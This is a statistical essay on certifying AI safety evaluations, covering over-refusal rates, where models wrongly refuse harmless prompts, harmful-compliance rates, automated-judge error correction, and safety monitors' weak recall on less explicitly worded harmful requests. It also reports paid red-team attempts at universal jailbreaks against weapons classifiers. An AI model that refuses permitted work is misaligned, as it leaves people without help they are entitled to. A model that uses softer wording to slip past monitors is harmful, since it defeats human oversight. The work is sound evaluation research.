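The reported XSTest rates seem to have the wrong denominator. They all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 450, the benchmark's total, but their margins of error fit samples of 250 for over-refusal and 200 for harmful compliance. For example, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate is given as 4.22%, which matches 19 out of 450 but no whole number out of 250. Dividing by the right denominators would raise that rate to 7.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate from 12.44% to 28%, close to its rate on OR-Bench.

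Disagreement between judges adds more uncertainty to harmful compliance rates than the limited number of prompts does. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. That gap is about 50 times the sampling margin of error of ±0.02 points, so adding prompts would not resolve it. Most disagreements were over answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

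Al Hasan and Biswas also had one author check 50 XSTest cases on which the judges supposedly disagreed. The author agreed with Llama in 47 of them and with Qwen in 41. That can't be right, because nobody can agree with both judges on a case where they disagree, so the two numbers should add up to no more than 50. Their own table of judge agreement also shows no disagreement at all on XSTest. The check therefore gives little reason to prefer Llama's verdicts. (The next section covers how to correct an error rate for a judge's mistakes.)

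### Do the two errors trade off?

The audit's near-zero correlation between the two errors, −0.032, seems to contradict earlier work. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also rejected more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The rank correlation between the two errors, over-refusal and answering toxic prompts, was therefore −0.89, a strong trade-off.

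The correlation of −0.032 depends heavily on one model. Airavata's over-refusal rate of 40.70% is nearly four times the next highest, and its harmful compliance is also high. Across the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.05. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is about −0.31 across all 21 models.

| Study | Models | What counts as an error on harmful prompts | Rank correlation between the errors | Approximate 95% interval |
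|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | Any response that isn't a refusal | −0.89 | −0.95 to −0.78 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | An unsafe answer | −0.31 | −0.66 to 0.15 |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 | A breach of medical ethics | −0.10 | −0.33 to 0.14 |

Twenty-one models are enough to rule out a trade-off as tight as the one in the first row, but not a moderate one, at least for the kinds of models and prompts in the audit. With 21 models, the true correlation would have to be about 0.58 to have an 80% chance of being detected. That figure is optimistic, because five of the models are from the Qwen family and three are Llama models, and the audit found that models from the same family behave alike. Unreliable judging of harmful compliance also pulls the correlation towards zero.

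Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Cui and colleagues compare one refusal rate with another, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, found a general tendency to refuse in 24 models. They used 576 requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and 192 control requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. The models ranked similarly by refusal rate on every pair of request types, with rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.88. If a study counts only unsafe answers, a model can do well on harmful prompts without refusing them, which weakens the link between the two scores.

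The choice of prompts also affects the result. The 0.89 figure comes from OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains only harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this selection exaggerates the results, and they consider the full set a better guide to normal use.

The trade-off is much clearer when developers adjust a single model, as the steering results suggested. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be both helpful and safe, and all four refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. The increases were about 35% and 55% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 20% and 10% for Mistral-large. Nakao and Takemoto tried a similar reminder on 17 models with high violation rates. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but one small medical model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 7.0%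 to 96.3%.

Nakao and Takemoto also found strong negative correlations within two model families, −0.89 for Claude and −0.82 for Gemini, but they ran this analysis after noticing the pattern in the data. Each correlation is based on only seven models, so the intervals are very wide (roughly −0.99 to −0.40 and −0.97 to −0.15). The pattern still fits the system-prompt results better than the idea that the two errors are unrelated.

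Training can reduce one kind of error without raising the other much. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding closely matched harmful and harmless prompts to the training data sharply reduced refusals of similar harmless prompts, while refusal of harmful ones stayed high. So developers should expect editing a system prompt to change both error rates, but when they retrain a model, they can't predict one rate from the other.

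### Monitors and the requests that a model would answer

A monitor's recall on a benchmark is measured on many harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately on the harmful requests that the model would answer, where the monitor is the only safeguard.

Karne tested four text classifiers, two probes, and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its states on known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The study measured recall on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each worded three ways, from least to most explicit.

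The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, responded eight times to every version. Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in the least explicit wording, 71 in the middle one and 12 in the most explicit one. These are the monitors' results on the least explicit wording:

| Monitor | AUC | Recall on 307 refused requests | Recall on 340 answered requests |
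|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The linear probe has an AUC of 0.91 but catches only about one in five of the requests that the model answers. This is partly because, as explained earlier, AUC is a poor guide to recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, and partly because the probe's misses are concentrated among the answered requests. Combining monitors did little to help. When pairs flagged a request if either monitor flagged it, with a shared limit of 1% false alarms, no pair beat the best single monitor.

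The answered requests do not appear to be simply milder. Karne sorted the requests into eight categories of harm, and in every category the text classifiers' combined recall was lower on answered requests than on refused ones. Two automated graders also compared the answers with the original requests. The model refused 344 requests in the most explicit wording but answered them in a softer one, and both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of these. The gap in recall varies a lot between monitors, though. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the ratio of the two recalls on the least explicit wording is only 1.1, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.3.

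Restricting the test to answered requests leaves far fewer items. This table follows Qwen3Guard through the three wordings:

| Wording | Recall on all 647 requests | Requests answered | Recall on answered requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least explicit | 40% | 340 | 26% | 21% to 31% |
| Middle | 89% | 71 | 69% | 57% to 79% |
| Most explicit | 99% | 12 | 75% (9 of 12) | 43% to 95% |

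On the most explicit wording, Qwen3Guard would easily pass a test for 90% recall on all 647 requests. On the 12 requests that the model answers, the data are consistent with a true recall anywhere from 43% to 95%. Even if Qwen3Guard had caught all 12, the one-sided lower bound would be only 78%, so 12 requests are too few to certify 90% recall. That would take at least 29 answered requests with no misses.

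The better the model is at refusing, the more requests this kind of test needs. The running example's plan needs 298 harmful items. If these all have to be requests that Gemma answers, the evaluator would need to start with about 570 requests in the least explicit wording, 2,700 in the middle wording, or 16,000 in the most explicit one. The evaluator would also have to repeat the test for each model. Qwen3-32B answered 482, 114 and 27 of the same requests in those three wordings, so the relevant items would differ even with the same monitor and threshold.

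An evaluator who wants to certify the model and monitor together can use a less demanding method, counting the harmful requests that get past both and dividing by all 647. For Qwen3Guard and the most explicit wording, that is 3 requests, or 0.5%, with an upper bound of 1.2%. For the least explicit wording, it is about 250, or 39%, compared with 53% without a monitor. These figures count a request as answered if even one of its eight responses was not a refusal, so the share of individual responses that do harm would be lower. Recall on answered requests is still the right measure for deciding whether a monitor is worth adding.

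### From benchmarks to deployment

Even a very precise benchmark rate applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark, and designers choose those prompts for their difficulty. Cui and colleagues explain that randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they wrote prompts that models were likely to refuse. The new pairs in *The Safety Operator* leave out harmless prompts with an obviously protective purpose, because models almost never refuse those. Over-refusal on the remaining prompts is about 18–20%, mostly because the designers left out the protective ones.

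The same model can therefore have very different error rates on different benchmarks. In the audit, Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of harmless prompts in BOLD, 11.12% in OR-Bench and 17.08% in ToxiGen, all with margins of error below half a percentage point. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.71% of harmful prompts in OR-Bench and 0.22% in ToxiGen. As the previous section explained, adding prompts to one benchmark does not reduce these differences.

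A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on which ordinary conversations are used to set its threshold. Karne applied the thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts to a second collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of its harmless prompts. Sampling error from setting a threshold on 10,000 prompts would typically move the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Qwen3Guard needed a much stricter threshold to get back to 1% on the second collection. It then let through 330 of the 344 requests that the model answered only in a softer wording, up from 245.

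Controlled sets are good for comparing systems and exposing specific weaknesses. Only the wording changed between versions of a request, so Karne could attribute the change in recall to the wording, which would be hard to do with live traffic. A bad enough result can also be decisive on its own. For example, a monitor that catches 4% of one important kind of request shouldn't be the only safeguard against it, however rare such requests are.

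A good result is harder to interpret. The *XSTest* paper warns that its harmful prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that over-refusal benchmarks mostly score each prompt separately, so they show how often a model refuses but not whether a small rewording that keeps the meaning would reverse its decision.

To predict a monitor's false-alarm rate in deployment, an evaluator has to know each kind of prompt's share of the traffic, because the rate can differ widely between kinds. In one of Karne's attempts to improve Qwen3Guard, a version trained on harmful requests in all three wordings caught 98% of held-out requests that the model answers in the least explicit wording. It flagged only 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 16.1% of the same prompts in a less explicit wording and 11.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. If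 harmless traffic contained only the first two kinds, this monitor would meet a 1% limit on false alarms only if less than about 2% of that traffic had the less explicit wording. None of these benchmarks provides that share, so the evaluator has to estimate it from live traffic.

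## Errors in the labels and in the automated judge

All the calculations so far assume that every test item is labeled correctly and that the evaluator reads every result correctly. In practice, some items are mislabeled, such as harmful prompts in the harmless set. When the system under test is a model that writes answers, an automated judge usually decides which answers are harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. A test of a model's answers can therefore suffer from both problems, while a test of a monitor suffers mainly from mislabeled items, because a monitor's flag needs no interpretation.

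### Misfiled items

Suppose a share u of the "harmless" set is really harmful. A good monitor flags most of those items, and each correct flag counts as a false alarm. With recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the expected observed false-alarm rate is

(1 − u)·f + u·r

The running example's monitor has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. If one in 400 "harmless" prompts is really harmful, the observed false-alarm rate rises to 0.74%, and the monitor's chance of passing the false-alarm test with 3,020 items falls from 94% to about 45%. The recall test is less sensitive to label errors. If one in 50 "harmful" prompts is really harmless, the chance of passing the recall test with 298 items falls from 95% to about 60%.

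OR-Bench shows how harmful prompts can get into a harmless set. According to *aiXamine* (2025), three language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, Mistral-7B responded to it, and the prompt was still added to the harmless set if the three models judged the response safe. But a refusal is also a safe response, so a harmful prompt could be added because Mistral-7B refused it.

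Labels are least reliable for borderline prompts. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset that were hard for a classifier to place. The relabeling changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A random sample of the dataset would probably contain far fewer mistakes.

Some developers reread the items their monitor seems to have gotten wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes 77% of its prompt monitor's apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels, but finds that most of the apparent false alarms were genuine. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a successor that checks answers, and reports that 66.6% of an intermediate version's 3,107 apparent errors were genuine. *GLiGuard* (2026) found enough debatable "safe" labels to conclude that its monitor's false-alarm rate is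 lower than measured.

An evaluator shouldn't simply subtract the disputed errors. The developers have an interest in the outcome, and rereading only the failures can raise the score but not lower it. If a harmful prompt is mislabeled as harmless and the monitor lets it through, it counts as a success although it is really a miss, and nobody rereads it. It would be fairer to give independent reviewers the apparent failures mixed with a random sample of apparent successes, without showing them the monitor's verdicts.

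Measuring harmful compliance requires a judge to assess the answers, because even a correct prompt label describes only the prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), prompt labels matched one human annotator's verdicts on the answers only 61% of the time and another's only 57%, mostly because models gave safe answers to malicious prompts.

### How a judge distorts the measured rate

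Let p be the true harmful compliance rate, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity in recognising harmful answers. By the formula that Collot and colleagues use to compare judges, the expected observed rate is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also marks 2% of safe ones as harmful. The observed rate is then 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. More test items only make the wrong number more precise:

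| Answers judged | Expected observed rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.88% | ±1.04 points |
| 10,000 | 2.88% | ±0.33 points |
| 100,000 | 2.88% | ±0.10 points |

With this judge, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have an observed rate of 2%, so no model, however safe, could reliably get a certificate for a 2% limit if the observed rate isn't corrected for the judge's errors.

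A judge can also make a model look safer than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction when the true rate equals (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp). This is 16.7% for the judge in the example, which overstates rates below that value and understates rates above it.

Automated judges err in both directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, the judge caught 183 of 186 harmful answers but also marked 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%) as harmful. In all 43, the model had refused and then added related but harmless content, such as prevention advice. In a sample of 600 answers, the judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of the harmful ones but rarely marked a safe one as harmful. The two judges agreed with human labels at similar rates (90.8% and 89.0%), so overall agreement doesn't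 show which way a judge is biased.

### Correcting the rate and dividing the labels

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on disease prevalence. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The denominator is the judge's Youden index, J. In the example, (2.88% − 2%)/0.88 recovers the true rate of 1%.

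Correcting an observed rate for classifier errors can produce a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a classifier that detects similar review comments. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the paper sets the corrected rate to zero when the observed rate is below 3.2%. A safety certificate still needs an upper bound on the true rate when the corrected rate is zero.

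The evaluator has to estimate Se and Sp from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With n judged test answers, h₁ human-labelled harmful answers and h₀ human-labelled safe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/h₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/h₁ ] / J²

With 10,000 test answers, 1,000 labelled safe answers and 100 labelled harmful ones, the standard error in the example is 0.53 percentage points. Judging a million test answers instead would reduce it only to 0.50, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity.

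Variance is lowest for a given budget when each sample size is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its term's numerator to the cost of one item. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an automated verdict, the best plan has about 12 test answers for each labelled safe answer, and 46 labelled safe answers for each labelled harmful one. In practice, the share of labelled answers that are harmful should be even smaller, because people must read about 100 random answers to find a harmful one.

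Lee and colleagues give a simpler rule for dividing the human labels, h₀/h₁ ≈ (1/q − 1)·√((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)), which here comes to only 15 safe answers per harmful one. The rule uses the observed rate in place of the true rate, which works only if the judge's errors are small compared with the rate being measured.

The same formulas apply to over-refusal, where the judge decides whether the model refused a harmless prompt. Refusal is usually easier to judge than harmful compliance (the judges in the 21-model audit agreed closely on the former but not the latter), so the answers to harmful prompts probably need more of the human labels.

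### Prediction-powered inference

People could also label a random sample of the test answers and ignore the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ·(judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Plain PPI sets λ to 1. PPI++, a refinement, chooses λ to minimise the variance, which gives a poor judge less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ has the lowest variance possible, provided the human-labelled answers are a random sample.

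The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for 11,100 answers with a true harmful compliance rate of 1%. People label 1,100 of them, and the judge's sensitivity is 90%.

| Method | Judge marks 2% of safe answers as harmful | Judge marks 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| PPI | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| PPI++ | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Human labels for all flagged answers and a random sample of the rest | 0.14 | 0.13 |

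With the less specific judge, Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI both do worse than human labels alone. For Rogan–Gladen to do better than human labels at this true rate, the judge would have to mark fewer than about 0.7% of safe answers as harmful, even if it could label unlimited answers. The method in the last row does best because people check every flagged answer, and few of the unflagged answers are harmful. But people would typically find only about one harmful answer in their sample of unflagged answers, so a certificate should use an exact bound for the unflagged answers.

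Results on real data are similar. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from the same website, and none was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone.

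Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled answers are not a random sample. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the example's judge on equal numbers of harmful and safe answers. In that set, the judge labels 4 percentage points fewer answers harmful than humans do, so plain PPI adds 4 points to the observed 2.88% and gives 6.9%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 1%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and the evaluation set.

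### Certifying a limit with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. It converts the limit L into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, L·Se + (1 − L)(1 − Sp). A model passes if its observed rate is below this by a margin that allows for uncertainty in both the test and the judge's estimated error rates.

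Suppose the limit is 2% and the model's true rate is 1%. The example's judge would flag 3.76% of answers as unsafe at the limit and 2.88% for the model. For 95% power, the normal formula gives about 1,550 answers with perfect labels and about 4,470 with this judge, if its sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If the evaluator has to estimate the specificity, that alone takes about 2,600 human-labelled safe answers, even with unlimited test answers. Having people label the 1,550 test answers instead would take fewer human labels.

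Feng and colleagues find that tests using PPI usually have more power than their own, but argue that explicit error rates help evaluators choose a judge. They call their control of false certificates a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. They also acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for rare failures. Evaluators should therefore check the test by simulation before using it for a 1% limit.

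### How many labelled positives a judge needs

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested scanners, which are language models that read the transcripts of AI agents, to look for flaws in benchmarks, such as answers that an agent could find without doing the task. The sampling problem is the same for a judge that looks for harm.

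Sensitivity was the hardest quantity to measure because only transcripts that actually have the flaw count towards it. Mohl and colleagues calculate that 100 verified positives would measure a sensitivity of 85% to within about ±8.5 points. The textbook formula gives ±7, which fits the lower bound of about 78% that they also report. Finding 100 positives means reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% have the flaw, or 10,000 answers if a model complies with harmful requests 1% of the time.

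Mohl and colleagues tried to save work by choosing transcripts according to the scanner's verdict, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones per benchmark, but they still found only 10 to 62 positives for each type of flaw. This sampling also over-represents flagged transcripts, which makes the raw counts misleading. GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 verified problems with answer formats, or 70%, but its estimated sensitivity was only 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, after each transcript was weighted by the number of transcripts it represented.

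Most of the 600 answers in *AI Security Leaderboard* came from a sample balanced between answers the judge had marked safe and answers it had marked harmful. If the 23.6% miss rate is not weighted to correct for this balance, and the judge marks most answers as safe in normal use, it probably misses more than 23.6% of harmful answers in normal use.

A judge that misses harm also weakens a zero-failure test. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% when no flaws turn up, Mohl and colleagues ask for about 75 human-graded transcripts, assuming 80% sensitivity, or about 120 scanner-graded ones, assuming 50%. These numbers fit the zero-failure formula with the limit multiplied by the sensitivity:

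n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − L·Se)

For a 1% limit and a judge with 76.4% sensitivity, this gives 391 answers instead of 299.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

Labelling answers separately for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. This can make models with the same rate of harmful compliance appear to differ. Suppose two models both have 1% harmful compliance, but the example's judge wrongly marks as harmful 2% of the first model's safe answers and 4% of the second's, perhaps because the second adds more explanation to its refusals. Correcting both results with the first model's error rates gives estimates of 1% for the first model and 3.25% for the second.

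Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which one judge had a Youden index (J) of 0.09 for one model's answers to a set of biology questions and 0.38 for another's. Applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before sharing any calibration data. The interval must include zero to justify sharing, but that isn't enough, since a small set of labels could easily miss a real difference.

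*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy on jailbroken answers also varied with the model, the type of attack and the topic. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which made for a difficult selection, so the result doesn't show how the four judges would perform on all answers, most of which are clear refusals.

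The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. In the running example, it would give 0.9% instead of 1%, and the shortfall would be much larger for a judge with low sensitivity.

### When the human labels are imperfect too

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree. The two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.57% of answers, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.664, but one marked 161 answers as harmful and the other 103. The published percentages imply a sample of 1,050 answers, 93 of which both annotators marked as harmful. The harmful compliance rate is therefore 15.3% according to one annotator and 9.8% according to the other. If the first annotator's labels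 are the truth, the second has a sensitivity of only 58%.

Medical researchers often have to plan studies without a perfect reference test. Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies*, start from a formula for estimating prevalence with an interval of total width w:

N = 4z²·q(1 − q) / (w·J)²

Their example is an intestinal infection with a prevalence of about 76%, and a blood test with 89% sensitivity and 67% specificity. For a 95% interval 10 points wide, this formula gives about 280 people with a perfect test and 905 with the blood test. (The paper prints 70 and 168, which don't match its own formula.)

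Even 905 is too few, because the formula assumes that the blood test's error rates are known exactly. If they are uncertain, adding more people eventually stops improving the precision. The same applies to a judge. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the example judge's specificity is between 97% and 99%. An observed rate of 2.88% is then compatible with any true rate from 0% to 2.1%, and a larger test can't narrow that range.

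Adding a second imperfect test can help, but two tests provide only three independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns: the prevalence, and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Dendukuri and colleagues therefore use prior information about the error rates. They also assume that the two tests err independently once the true condition is fixed. Language-model judges don't seem to err independently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, each judge was considerably less accurate on answers that all the others had got wrong, and the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. Agreement among similar judges can therefore give false confidence.

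Feng and colleagues leave human disagreement to future work, and Lee and colleagues assume that a fixed procedure has already resolved it. An evaluator can write that procedure before the test, specifying, for instance, how much practical detail makes an answer harmful and who decides disputed cases. If reasonable annotators still disagree, a cautious evaluator would certify the model only if it meets the limit under each annotator's labels separately.

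## Live traffic and paid attackers as evidence

Live traffic has the real mix of requests that a monitor will face, which benchmarks lack. Nearly all of it is harmless, so it provides good evidence about false alarms but little about missed harmful requests. Laboratories therefore also pay people to attack their systems and count how often the attacks succeed.

### What rarity does

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Someone labelling randomly chosen requests would have to read about a million to find 100 harmful ones, and about three million to find the 298 required by the plan in the running example.

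Rarity also means that most flags are wrong. The last two columns show the share of false alarms among the flags raised by a monitor with 95% recall.

| Harmful share of requests | Random labels needed to find 100 harmful requests | 0.5% false-alarm rate | 0.05% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 84% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 98% | 84% |

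In the last row, the running example's monitor meets both of its limits, yet 98% of its flags are false. For half of its flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) notes that 50% precision implies 99.99% accuracy when positives are this rare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful items than any deployment, so a monitor's F1 on a benchmark predicts little about how it will behave in use.

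Rarity makes the false-alarm rate easy to bound, however. Every false alarm is a flag, so if the monitor flags a share F of all requests and a share p of them are harmful, then

false-alarm rate ≤ F / (1 − p)

If the monitor flags 5,095 of a million requests, its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.51% when harm is rare, and at most 0.57% even if one request in ten is harmful. Sampling error adds about 0.01 percentage points. The evaluator can therefore certify that the false-alarm rate is within a 1% limit without labelling any requests.

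### Reviewing only what the monitor flagged

Recall is much harder to measure, because developers usually review flagged requests and leave the rest unread. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only if a blood test result is above a threshold, so researchers learn little about cancer in the other men. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positives makes sensitivity (recall) look too high and specificity too low.

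In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the running example's monitor flags 95 of the harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests find that 1.9% of them are harmful, which is the monitor's true precision. But they never see the five misses, so recall appears to be 100%. Every harmless request they read is a false alarm, so specificity appears to be zero.

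The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, requires reviewing some unflagged requests too. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the share of positives among checked cases to estimate the number among unchecked ones. Suppose reviewers read a random 20,000 of the 995,000 or so unflagged requests. About 90% of the time they would find nothing harmful and estimate recall at 100%, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to 147 misses, and recall could be as low as 39%. Otherwise they would usually find one harmful request, count it as about 50, and estimate recall at 66%. The simulation study on verification bias likewise concludes that these corrections are inadequate when a test has few false negatives.

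Stratified sampling by score gives better estimates. Reviewers divide the traffic into bands by the monitor's score and read a larger share of the bands where harmful requests are more likely. If band h has N_h requests, of which reviewers read n_h and find x_h harmful, the estimated number of harmful requests is

Σ N_h · x_h / n_h

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared stratified sampling, with 60 items from each of ten bands, with simple random sampling, repeating each 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with stratified sampling. If these are standard deviations, as their size suggests, random sampling would need about six times as many labels to be as precise. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) tested sampling methods that favour the most informative items, and they estimated F1 better than both random and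 stratified sampling on five of six datasets.

In the example, suppose that four of the five misses are among the 20,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores. Reviewers read 10,000 of these and 10,000 of the other 975,000. About 99% of the time they will find nothing harmful in the lower-scoring group, and their estimate of recall will then be between 92% and 100%.

The certified lower bound on recall falls to about 24%, though, because finding no harmful requests among 10,000 labeled from the lower band is still consistent with about 290 in the whole band. Showing that the band contains no more than five would require labeling about 383,000 requests, or 39% of the band, and finding none harmful. Stratified sampling works well for estimating recall, but it helps certify a lower bound only if the evaluator assumes that low-scoring requests are safe. That assumption is weakest for attackers,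 who are trying to get a low score.

A second automated judge could screen all the unflagged requests, and people would check only the ones it flags. This would find many of the monitor's misses with little human review, but not those the judge also overlooks.

### Joining a curated test to live traffic

Medical researchers often test a new diagnostic first on known patients and healthy volunteers, and later on a cohort of ordinary patients. The first kind of study is small and quick but tends to overestimate the test's accuracy. *A Seamless Design* (Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf, 2025) gives rapid COVID-19 tests as an example. The World Health Organization wanted at least 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Of the tests examined in Germany, 79% met this criterion in studies that used severely ill patients and blood donations from before the pandemic. In later cohort studies, average sensitivity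 was 73% for people with symptoms and 54.7% for those without.

They propose running the two studies as one:

1. Recruit ordinary patients from the start.
2. After 10% to 30% of the planned number, add known cases from elsewhere until there are as many people with the disease as without it.
3. Stop if the estimated sensitivity or specificity is below a futility boundary, which is set somewhat lower than the minimum acceptable value.
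4. Otherwise, finish recruiting, discard the added cases and analyse only the ordinary patients.

The study can stop early only for failure, because the added cases may be unusually easy to detect. Some patients count in both analyses, which could bias the final result. In simulations of 7,776 scenarios, this bias was small unless the study was very likely to stop early. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues recommend futility boundaries at least 10 percentage points below the expected values.

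For a monitor, live requests correspond to the ordinary patients, and curated harmful prompts correspond to the added cases. The early check would work well, since a monitor that does badly on curated prompts isn't worth a long trial. But discarding the curated prompts at the end would leave almost nothing for measuring recall, because 50,000 live requests would include about five harmful ones if one in 10,000 is harmful. An evaluator can therefore use live traffic to certify the false-alarm rate but usually has to keep the curated prompts for recall, and should state this in the certificate.

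### Anthropic's 2025 classifier study

Anthropic has published two studies that use both live traffic and paid attackers. They concern classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested several versions:

| Version | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Evidence on harmful requests |
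|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of traffic | 183 active attackers, an estimated 4,720 hours |
| Improved method, same weapons categories | About 1.74% | Replayed prompts from the attacks on the prototype |
| Improved method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 5,681 held-out attack prompts, 95% blocked |

The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, a rate Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractically high, so its resistance to attack is weak evidence about a version that people could use. They also acknowledge that the old prompts they replayed against the improved version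 had not been designed to attack it.

The chemical-weapons version has figures for both types of error, with sample sizes. Without classifiers, the model blocked only 14% of the 5,681 attack prompts. These prompts are far from independent because they all target the same ten questions. If the correlation within a question is 0.05, they are equivalent to about 190 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 8%. If the correlation is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 50, the upper bound exceeds 12%, and the system would fail a 90% recall requirement.

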